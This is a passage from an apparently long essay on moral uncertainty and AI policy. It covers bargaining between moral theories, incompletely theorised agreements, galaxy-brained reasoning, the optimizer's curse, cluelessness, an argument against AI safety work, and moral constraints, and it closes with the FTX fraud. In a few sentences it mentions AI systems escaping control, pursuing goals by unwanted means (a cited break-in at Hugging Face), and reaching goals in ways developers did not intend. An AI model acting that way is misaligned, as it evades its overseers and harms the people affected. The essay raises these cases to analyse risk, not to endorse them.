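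The result of bargaining can also depend on how many decisions a person considers at once. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she takes the decisions one at a time, under bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she can trade one off against the other, so she kills nobody and gives the money to work on extinction risk. The second answer is clearly better, but nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together. The moral parliament has the same problem, and its majority makes concessions only because the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery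 will decide the outcome.

Deals between moral theories work best when people can divide their resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is bad to create anybody. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel each other out. On both theories it would be better to spend everything on bed nets against malaria, so she should do that. A funder with doubts about AI could look for projects that are likewise better than a split on both theories. An AI company deciding whether to train a dangerous system can't divide the decision in this way, although it may be able to change the timing or the safeguards.

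In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness with adjusted scales over bargaining. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the choice an open question. The result of just one of these methods is therefore not enough reason to take a drastic step, such as the engineer's gamble.

### Agreement without shared reasons

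A government can't settle its citizens' moral disagreements by assigning credences to their views, because the citizens would also disagree about whose credences to use. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies would always contain conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and that only an oppressive state could make everyone accept one of them. His argument rules out making any such doctrine the official basis of a constitution, including utilitarianism and Catholicism.

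In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) looked for political principles that people could support on the basis of their different doctrines. A Catholic might defend freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls contrasted this overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits each side's interests. People who support a principle on moral grounds should keep to it even after they become strong enough to break it. He admitted that such a consensus is not always possible.

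Rawls was writing about constitutions and other basic institutions, so his theory applies more to who should control an AI regulator than to what the regulator should do on a given day. Many realists would also be content with a truce. Williams, who put legitimacy before morality, thought that Rawls too put morality before politics.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement. Utilitarians and Kantians can both support a speed limit without settling what makes an act right. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that judges often work this way. They agree on a result and narrow reasons for it, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also describes the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom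 of speech" but not on what it covers.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful systems. They recommend incompletely theorised agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Their examples are norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on using AI to watch and manipulate people. One person may support those limits because of what companies do with personal data today, and another because a future government might use AI to make its values permanent.

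Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence. These cases make the claim plausible, but many other things affected both outcomes, and Stix and Maas chose only three cases in all.

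Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. For example, the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws agreed on what to stop but not on what to accept instead. An early agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst result, according to Stix and Maas, is agreement on a principle too vague to require anything. One of Burnham's four guardrails, "the use of AI for good", is nearly that vague.

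### Incident reports and a permanent ban

People with very different outlooks can support a law that makes AI companies report serious safety incidents to the government. Someone who fears extinction wants early warning of systems that escape control. A campaigner against present harms wants to know who has been hurt, and a national security official wants to hear about stolen models. A libertarian who dislikes bans may accept disclosure as the least intrusive rule available. California and New York have passed such laws.

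Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of support is enough to justify a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, consensus theorists require reasons that citizens share or can at least assess, while convergence theorists allow citizens to have different reasons. The incident law would probably satisfy both, since nearly everyone understands why a government should hear about serious accidents. Its supporters can be open with each other about their other reasons, as long as they leave the dispute about those reasons unsettled.

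A permanent ban on superintelligence would divide the same people. Those who mainly want humans to survive and stay in charge might welcome it. Total utilitarians might support a ban that lasted until the technology was safe, but could regard a permanent one as an existential catastrophe because of the future it would rule out. People who care only about those now alive, and who hope that AI will cure ageing, might object to even a ten-year ban. Campaigners could keep more of these people united by stating the conditions for lifting the ban, though they would then argue about the conditions.

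### Credence and power

In the engineer's imaginary parliament, moral views get seats in proportion to her credence in them. If she gives 30% credence to the view that future people count as much as present ones, that view gets 30 of 100 delegates. In a real legislature, future people have no votes, and neither would AIs that turned out to be sentient, so their interests count only as much as present voters and politicians choose to care about them. Rawls's theory also begins with citizens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* notes that he suggested it could extend to animals but did not show how. Political influence also depends on money, organisation and office as well as numbers of votes. A company that can spend millions on elections has more say than its employees' votes would give it, whatever the merits of its views.

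Real bargaining also has a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no deal. If lawmakers can't agree on how to regulate frontier AI, companies carry on building it, so anyone who is happy with that can hold out for better terms. The safety groups that rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft had a similar advantage on a smaller scale, because the state laws stayed in force without it. Neither advantage depends on how strong the moral argument is.

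Political agreement still provides consent and a way to correct mistakes, both of which the engineer's calculation lacks. The people who will live with the result have had some part in choosing it, or at least in choosing those who did. Before a law passes, people who reject its author's moral theory can point out mistakes, and afterwards they can campaign to repeal it. The engineer's hundred delegates know only what she knows, so they share any mistake she makes about how the AI will behave.

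A defender of individual reasoning can reply that people with power often agree at the expense of people without it. For much of the eighteenth century, Britain's Parliament was largely content with the slave trade, and the people being traded had no say. Future people have even less chance of being heard, since they can't protest or revolt. A legislator also can't decide how to vote, or a campaigner what to propose, just by looking for agreement, because somebody has to form a view before others can agree with it. One of the four methods may help them form that view with less bias towards the people taking part in the decision.

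A realist can accept all of this as advice about what to argue for. But when the engineer assigns delegates to future people, she gives more weight to her own opinion of what they would want, and none of them can tell her that she has misunderstood. A society can do somewhat better by having someone represent future people who must answer for it in public. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who reviews the decisions of public bodies and makes recommendations but cannot overrule them. The commissioner may also be wrong about what future people need, but anyone in Wales can read the recommendations and object.

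## How elaborate arguments go wrong

The engineer who would gamble humanity's future on a theory she is 99% sure is false did her arithmetic correctly. She followed a respectable method to a conclusion that most people would immediately reject. This is called galaxy-brained reasoning, after an internet meme in which a brain glows brighter as the ideas beside it get worse. Very often, it leads to a conclusion the reasoner already wanted.

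### Arguments that fit any conclusion

Finding the flaw in an elaborate argument can take days, and a clever person can produce another one in the meantime. In his November 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests judging styles of argument instead, by how hard it is to abuse them to support something one has already decided for other reasons. He thinks an argument that could justify any conclusion gives no support to the one it is used for.

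Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies are unable to slow down. Suppose also that the head of one would say a slowdown is impossible 90% of the time if that were true, and 80% of the time if it were false, because the claim suits the company. Hearing the claim should then raise the listener's confidence that a slowdown is impossible from 50% to only 53%. A count of votes in a legislature is harder to distort. If a campaigner could show a favourable count 90% of the time when a bill can pass and 20% of the time when it can't, seeing one should raise a listener's confidence that the bill can pass from 50% to 82%.

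Several of the styles of argument Buterin criticises are common in debates about AI, and realists use them at least as much as utilitarians do. One is the claim that something is inevitable, so nobody should bother resisting it, which appeals to people who pride themselves on facing facts. But suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and each correctly believes that the other nine would carry on without it. One company's withdrawal would change little, but all ten together could prevent the system from being built. Even if the system is certain to arrive, resistance could still affect when it arrives and what safeguards it has.

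Appeals to the far future can outweigh any harm in the present. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live in the future first seems to favour developing technology quickly, but he then uses it to argue for caution. A reader who stopped halfway would think it supported the opposite policy. A realist statesman can similarly justify starting a war today by predicting that it will prevent a worse one in thirty years, by which time nobody can hold him to the prediction.

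Some arguments recommend gathering power now in order to do good with it later. An altruist and a crook behave the same way for most of such a plan, so nobody can tell them apart until it is too late to matter. Sam Bankman-Fried said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. The realist on LessWrong who wanted political and capital arms for AI safety had more modest hopes, but would have faced the same difficulty. People who say they do more good from within a harmful organisation, as ministers in bad governments often have, can say they helped if it improves and that it would have been even worse without them if it doesn't.

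These arguments can still be true, since rivals sometimes do carry on and insiders sometimes do prevent harm. Buterin's test is about how much an argument should sway a listener, especially when the person making it benefits from it. He suggests holding firm principles that slick reasoning cannot override and avoiding incentives that distort judgement.

### Ten plausible steps

An argument can also go wrong without any dishonesty, just by being long. Imagine a founder who wants to make AI safe by building it first. The company must raise the money, hire the best researchers, train the strongest model, keep its lead, keep control of its own board, win the government's trust, and so on through ten steps. The founder thinks each is 90% likely to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If success is worth +10 and failure −10, because a failed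 attempt has only sped up the race, the plan's expected value is

0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × (−10) = −3.

The plan is therefore a bad one, even though every step is likely. That verdict is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If each step is 95% likely, the chance of success is 60% and the expected value is +2. The decision depends on the difference between 90% and 95%, and nobody can tell by introspection whether they are 90% or 95% sure that a board will stay loyal.

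The same multiplication can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won. The stages were not independent, because whatever helped a candidate through the early ones would also help in the later ones. A sceptic can make AI risk look unlikely in the same way, by listing enough conditions that must all hold. Some conclusions also don't depend on a single chain. If three independent chains each have a 35% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 72%.

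### Picking the best of many estimates

People who want to do the most good usually compare many options and choose the one that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that they should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are unbiased. An option can come top because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and the top option is more likely than the rest to have been overestimated.

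An example reproduced in the forum article *Optimizer's curse* has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within one point of the truth. On average, the best-looking option will seem to be worth 0.85. With twenty worthless options the figure is nearly 1.9, and with a thousand it is above 3. Considering more options therefore makes the best-looking one seem more valuable, even when all of them are worthless.

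The usual correction is to pull each estimate back towards what is typical, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use a Bayesian method of this sort. Suppose the true values of charitable projects average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied project has an estimated value of 2, with an error of 0.5, and a speculative project has an estimated value of 5, with an error of 3. The corrected values are

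- well-studied: 2 × 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 1.6
- speculative: 5 × 1²/(1² + 3²) = 0.5

After adjustment, the project that looked two and a half times as good is less than a third as good. But the size of the adjustment depends on how much the projects' true values differ. If the true values of speculative projects have a standard deviation of 3, the adjusted value is 2.5 and the speculative project is still the better choice. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more. People who work on existential risk believe that a few projects matter enormously more than the rest. If they are right, the optimizer's curse is a weaker objection to them than it seems, though they can't use their own estimates to prove that projects differ this much.

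Wanting a particular answer makes both problems worse. A founder who would enjoy running a large company can turn a plan's expected value from −3 to +2 by rounding the probability of each of its ten steps up from 90% to 95%, and no single adjustment will look dishonest. People also tend to stop thinking when they reach an answer they like. If an honest assessment has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad plan, someone who reassesses the plan until it passes, up to five times, will approve it 67% of the time.

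Feedback normally limits this. An engineer whose bridges fall down learns from the failure or loses customers. Plans for the far future get no such correction, and Mechanize, an AI company with an obvious commercial interest in the matter, makes this complaint against people who fear AI in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. The objection is partly fair, because nobody would survive to record the book's main prediction coming true. But some of its premises can be tested on existing systems. The break-in at Hugging Face supported the premise that AI will pursue goals by unwanted means, and years of well-behaved agents would have counted against it.

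### Not knowing whether an act helps or harms

A plan's value can be hard to estimate, and sometimes it is unclear whether the value is even positive. Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of it from a serious one.

The harmless form of cluelessness applies to everything anyone does. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. The consequences then include the whole lives of those children and their descendants. The good and bad effects don't simply cancel out. If ten thousand independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 80 away from zero. Greaves concludes that nobody can know whether helping the old lady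 will turn out for the best. She doesn't think this should worry anyone, because for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does, so the expected effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between harmless and worrying cluelessness and concludes that the problem is worse than she thinks.

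The problem is serious when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the young children it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population for generations, which could matter more than the lives counted. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

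Public warnings about AI have the same structure. They may make governments careful, or convince them that AI is worth racing for. Call the first result +10 and the second −10. If a campaigner can say only that the chance of the good result is between 30% and 90%, the expected value of a warning is between −4 and +8. Greaves considers the possibility that a rational person should keep the whole range rather than settle on one number. Under a permissive rule called maximality, an act is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every point in the range, so both warning people and keeping quiet are acceptable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that many of effective altruists' rankings of causes conflict with reasonable assumptions of this kind.

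DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that concern for everyone's welfare across all of space and time never justifies preferring one action to another. To prefer an action on those grounds, he says, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. But people have only a crude idea of the possible futures, and some futures have not occurred to them at all. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this is only more uncertainty, and that people can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can weigh outcomes they cannot describe.

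His best evidence would be cases in which a new consideration turned an apparently good act into a bad one. In *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, he suggested campaigns against eating beef. They looked good for animals until people considered that many who gave up beef would switch to chicken, which takes far more animals to produce the same amount of meat. Another participant doubted his examples, arguing that Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard by 2011, so those who raised the alarm about AI had misjudged a known risk rather than missed an unknown one. This matters because people can get better at estimating a risk they know about.

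The forum then held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of support in place of a yes or no. One of his measures takes the gap between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. The warning about AI has a midpoint of 2 and a half-width of 6, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the warning scores a third, which is mild support for giving it rather than staying silent. The judge Jesse Clifton doubted that anyone could fix the ends of the ranges firmly enough to calculate such a score. Clifton also pointed out that staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be the best choice on one reasonable set of probabilities and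 terrible on another set, which would favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

Another response is to leave out whatever one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) formalise this approach in *Bracketing Cluelessness* and conclude that it favours causes with nearer-term benefits. The main objection is that their rules can rank options in a circle, as happened with the three parties that could not settle on an AI policy. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues more simply that if DiGiovanni is right, there is no impartial reason to do anything in particular, so one may as well act as though he is wrong. DiGiovanni had already argued that other reasons for action, such as honesty and compassion, would remain.

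Even if he is right, the argument weakens the case of total utilitarians much more than that of people who want their families to survive the next thirty years. He accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have often succeeded at similar things. A campaigner predicting a vote in parliament partly meets these conditions, but nobody predicting what a galaxy full of digital minds would be like does. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the boundary between the two kinds of case is unclear, and the survival of people now alive probably falls somewhere in between. Weber's politician avoids most of the problem because he answers only for what he can foresee. But he still has to know whether his next step makes a disaster more or less likely, and some philosophers have questioned whether we can know this even for research on AI safety.

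### The argument against safety work

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safety measures for AI may be like chalk given to a climber who is certain to fall. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the eventual fall. If she asks a bystander for it when she is four feet above the ground, the bystander should refuse, because a fall from that height would break a few bones, while a fall from the top would kill her.

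Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and they invite readers to find the false premise. The first premise is that an AI system will certainly fail at some point, where a failure means something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that nobody should work on AI safety.

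The assumption that failure is certain is an obvious candidate for the mistake, but replacing certainty with a probability does not by itself justify safety work. If safety research gives an even chance that no disaster ever happens, but makes any disaster that does happen three times as deadly, expected deaths rise by half. However, once a system can kill everyone, a stronger one can hardly kill more, so any chance of preventing failure then counts in favour of safety work. Cappelen and colleagues grant that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only below it. They doubt that there is one, since an AI could also enslave or torture people for ever.

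They also argue directly that failure is certain. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Near-perfect control becomes harder and harder to achieve, while destruction needs no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, one bad fluctuation would be enough to cause failure. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. *AI Survival Stories*, which two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, wrote with Simon Goldstein, discusses four ways that humanity might survive, including two in which AI never becomes so powerful.

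A risk that recurs every year doesn't make disaster certain if it falls fast enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of control over AI as a hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe (1 − e⁻⁰·¹²). If the hazard stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe within twenty years would be 91%. If it halved every year, the hazards would add up to 0.24 over all future time, and the chance that catastrophe ever happened would be 21%. In this model, what researchers learn now keeps protecting later and stronger systems. The model doesn't establish how fast the hazard would fall, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

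The premise that safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails is the weakest of the four. It is false for a halt in development, which is like talking the climber down. A commenter made this objection when Cappelen and colleagues posted the paper online, noting that a pause is the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky argue for. The paper itself lists a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies its argument might support. The premise is also doubtful for measures that limit what a system can reach or do.

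Another gap is in the step from the first failure to what follows it. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still the right thing to do. They reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early one might make people more careful. That may be true, but the climber's low fall helps her only because broken bones stop her from climbing. AI companies have had small failures and carried on. Withholding safety measures could therefore lead to several small disasters followed by the large one. Cappelen and colleagues mention a similar thought in a footnote, calling it somewhat naive but admitting that they have no knock-down argument against it.

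The argument fails as a case against safety work in general, but the danger it describes is real. Some safety research mainly makes a powerful product fit to sell, which brings in money for a more powerful one. Another commenter, who designs alignment methods, admitted having worried about this privately. By Buterin's standard the argument is easy to abuse, since any company that wanted to cut its safety budget could quote it. Researchers who use it as intended would ask whether each project will make anyone build faster.

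### Strange conclusions that were right

Someone who rejected every strange conclusion would avoid all these mistakes but make others. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham concluded from utilitarian principles that the state had no good reason to punish sex between men. Nearly everyone in England would have found this monstrous, and he did not dare publish it. The common view was wrong, and it persisted for well over a century. Concern about AI was also once a standard example of far-fetched thinking. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

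People remember the strange ideas that turned out to be right and forget the rest, so a list of vindicated eccentrics is another case of picking winners from a large pool. Even so, the occasional success can justify giving every strange idea a hearing. If one far-fetched warning in twenty is correct, investigating each takes one unit of resources, and heeding the correct one saves 100 units, then investigating all twenty uses 20 units and saves 100. Acting drastically on all twenty could easily use far more than it saved.

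In *Effective altruism and common sense*, Vinding (2021) thinks that effective altruists sometimes rely too much on clever abstraction and too little on common sense. He doesn't think common sense should always win, though, since impartiality and the importance of numbers are abstract ideas too. A comment on *Effective altruism’s implicit epistemology* adds a reason to treat new arguments differently from old ones. An argument seems speculative partly because few people have thought about it, so the evidence against it may not have turned up yet. Critics have spent many years looking for flaws in the case for AI risk. They have weakened some versions of it, and many of the people who build AI systems have come to believe it. The argument against safety work has had much less scrutiny, and readers found a serious gap in it almost at once.

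It also helps to check whether an argument has faced tests it could have failed. People who feared AI expected that systems trained to reach a goal would sometimes reach it in ways their developers had not intended, and this has happened repeatedly. The time of perils hypothesis, on which much of the value of the far future depends, has passed no comparable test. Its defenders can answer, as Adelstein did, that even a small chance that it is true is enough. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, calls this kind of reply "the nontrivial probability gambit". Thorstad objects that such claims were not very plausible to begin with, and a modest probability needs evidence as much as a high one does.

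How much proof an argument needs also depends on the action it is used to justify. The founder's ten-step plan is a bad bet at 35% because failure loses 10 points. If failure lost nothing, the same plan would have an expected value of +3.5 and would be well worth trying. A researcher who publishes a new way to test models for dangerous abilities may be relying on just as long a chain of guesses about who will use it. If one guess is wrong, usually the paper just goes unread, and other researchers can point out the mistake. A founder who keeps the plan private doesn't get that help, and may not learn which step was wrong until the company has already sped up the race.

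## Moral rules as a safeguard

A founder who cannot tell whether a ten-step argument has gone wrong could decide in advance that some acts are off limits, whatever the argument concludes. Buterin recommends firm principles for this reason. Philosophers call such a principle a constraint, meaning a moral rule, such as a ban on fraud or killing, that holds even when breaking it seems to do more good. Sometimes breaking a constraint really would do more good. Whether constraints are still worth keeping depends largely on how often people are wrong when they think they have found an exception.

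### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that people often misjudge whether it would be right to seize power, and that they predictably err toward thinking it would. Revolutionaries tend to start out believing that they are morally better than the rulers they want to replace, and then power corrupts them too. Yudkowsky suggests that this tendency may have evolved because ancestors who sincerely meant to serve the tribe, and then served themselves, passed it on to their descendants. If so, a person's feeling that seizing power would be right is poor evidence that it would be. He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. He proposes a rule that sounds contradictory: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when that would benefit the tribe. The rule covers cases in which cheating really would help because, if it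 covered only those in which cheating *seems* to help, people would reply that in their case it really does.

A hypothetical example shows how always following such a rule could do more good than breaking it whenever that seems best. Suppose a leader has 1,000 chances to break a rule, and breaking it would do good in 20 of them. The leader recognises all 20, but self-interest makes 98 of the other 980 look just as good. Only 17% of the 118 apparent exceptions are therefore real. If a real exception is worth +10 and a false one −10, acting on all 118 yields 200 − 980 = −780, while never breaking the rule yields 0.

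Anyone worried about extinction can object that one justified exception to a moral rule might save humanity, which would outweigh the harm from all the mistaken ones. This is the problem of fanaticism again, and a defence of constraints based only on expected value can't fully answer it. But a mistaken exception could do just as much harm, because someone who wrongly believes they must control the first superintelligence to save the world might destroy it. Their belief that the stakes justify an exception also comes from the same biased judgment as the rest of their argument.

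Yudkowsky thinks a consequentialist who understands human brains will adopt moral constraints, but he doesn't think these constraints are basic moral truths. Beings who exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would be too afraid to do even harmless things. Philosophers like to stipulate that pushing one man in front of a train will certainly save five others. A human could answer that nobody with a human brain is ever entitled to such certainty, but Yudkowsky considers this answer a dodge because circumstances can force people to make such choices.

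He would exempt a well-designed AI, because he regards corruption by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear in its code by chance. A commenter asked how corrupted humans could build or check such a system. The objection is stronger now because developers no longer expect to write an AI's motives line by line, and they train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Hare's two levels

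The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had already worked out a more general theory of this kind, two-level utilitarianism, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). People think at the intuitive level when they follow simple, firmly held principles, such as telling the truth, and at the critical level when they work out which acts or principles would have the best consequences. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias in its own favour, which could do all its moral thinking at the critical level, and "proles", who have every human weakness to an extreme degree and need principles for everything. Real people are a mixture of the two. Hare thought they should use critical thinking in calm moments to choose principles to live by and teach their children, and mostly stick to them under pressure. They need critical thinking again when principles conflict or when a case is too unusual for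 the principles to fit.

Building a superintelligence is about as unusual as a case can be, so its builders could easily claim Hare's permission to calculate consequences instead of following moral rules. But they are short of time, competing with rivals and likely to profit from one of the answers. Hare warned that people in such conditions tend to bias the result in their own favour.

Other philosophers doubted that the two levels could coexist. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought that keeping a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good was "rule worship". Hare could reply that people seldom know this. Bernard Williams's objection is harder to answer. He doubted that a person could be deeply committed to honesty while regarding that commitment as a device for producing welfare. If the commitment produces welfare only when people don't see it that way, a thoughtful utilitarian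 will have trouble relying on it.

### Secret morality

Derek Parfit took this difficulty further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Perhaps the world would go better if nobody believed consequentialism, because people who calculate consequences cheat too often. Consequentialists would then have a reason to give up their own belief. Parfit called such a theory self-effacing, but denied that this makes it false. If Satan arranged for belief in the true theory to have terrible effects, the theory would still be true. Parfit is right about the logic, but a campaigner deciding what to do needs a theory that people can safely use.

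A society might try to solve the problem by letting only a few people believe the theory. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An exception to a moral rule may do good when a few well-informed people make it but great harm if everyone copies them. Sidgwick concluded that an act that would be wrong in public can be right in secret. He also saw that this opinion would be dangerous if it spread, so he wrote that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

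Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. An elite hides the reasons for its decisions from the people it rules, so they cannot object to those reasons, and encourages them to keep moral beliefs that it does not share. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010), arguing that it is right to do an act secretly if it does the most good and only publicity would make it harmful.

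Their conclusion follows if the person acting has judged the case correctly, but secrecy makes a mistake much less likely to be discovered. Suppose the leader with 118 apparent exceptions shared the reasons for them with outsiders, who caught nine in ten of the false exceptions and approved all the real ones. Acting on the exceptions that remained would yield 200 − 98 = +102, better than never breaking the rule. Acting in secret would still yield −780. A person who accepts Yudkowsky's account of the human mind should therefore be most suspicious of the exceptions that Sidgwick wanted to keep quiet.

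### Dirty hands

Political realists have long doubted that anyone can govern while keeping every moral rule. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli warned that a man who tries to be good in everything will come to ruin among so many who are not good. He concluded that a prince must learn how not to be good, and use that knowledge when he needs it.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). In one of his examples, a decent candidate can win an election only by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt local boss. In another, a national leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought that such a leader might do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral crime, because the rule against torture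 still applied and the leader had broken it. A utilitarian would say that if the torture was right, the leader is guilty of nothing, though it may be useful for leaders to feel bad. Walzer wanted leaders with scruples, who would find such orders hard to give, and he wanted them to face some penalty afterwards, though he admitted that there was usually nobody to impose it.

Most cases of dirty hands in AI politics resemble the candidate's more than the torturer's. A campaigner may have to share a platform with people whose motives she dislikes, and a minister may have to withhold part of an intelligence warning, but neither has to defraud or kill anyone. Politicians can therefore be less than fully candid and still follow a short list of moral rules without exception.

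Walzer's torture case challenges even the short list, and in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he allowed one exception, for a "supreme emergency". He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when it faced a Nazi victory and had no other way to strike back. The danger had to be imminent and extraordinary in kind, and he left the decision to leaders responsible for a whole political community, not to private citizens. Human extinction is an extraordinary danger, so people who think it is imminent may believe that Walzer's exception covers them. But governments can continue to make an exception after the emergency ends. Britain kept bombing long after its emergency had passed, and most of the German civilians it killed died in that later period.

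### The collapse of FTX

Most people who say that utilitarianism is dangerous have in mind Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to play and to keep playing. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

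Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money. People who spend a fortune on themselves get less from each extra million, so they have good reason to stop gambling. He argued that each extra million a donor gives does nearly as much good as the one before, and that donors should therefore accept far greater risks.

FTX secretly let Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, use its customers' deposits. Alameda used the money to repay lenders, make investments, buy property and fund political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years. Kaplan found that investors and lenders had lost another $3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied in court and tried to influence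 a witness. The defence argued that customers would probably get their money back through the bankruptcy. Kaplan replied that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins is not entitled to a shorter sentence.

The best evidence that utilitarianism played a part came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought utilitarian attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing failed. He had also told her he would toss a coin if one side would destroy the world and the other would make it more than twice as good. Ellison said she had become more comfortable with dishonesty over her years at the firm. She hoped her testimony would earn her a lighter sentence, but Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen makes the story about the coin easy to believe.

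There is also evidence that the philosophy was partly for show. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he more or less agreed, though he later tried to explain that away. The fraud itself followed a familiar pattern. Lenders wanted their money back, and the people in charge had access to other people's money, so they took it, hid what they had taken and hoped to replace it. People with no interest in moral philosophy commit fraud too, as Bernard Madoff did for decades on a larger scale.

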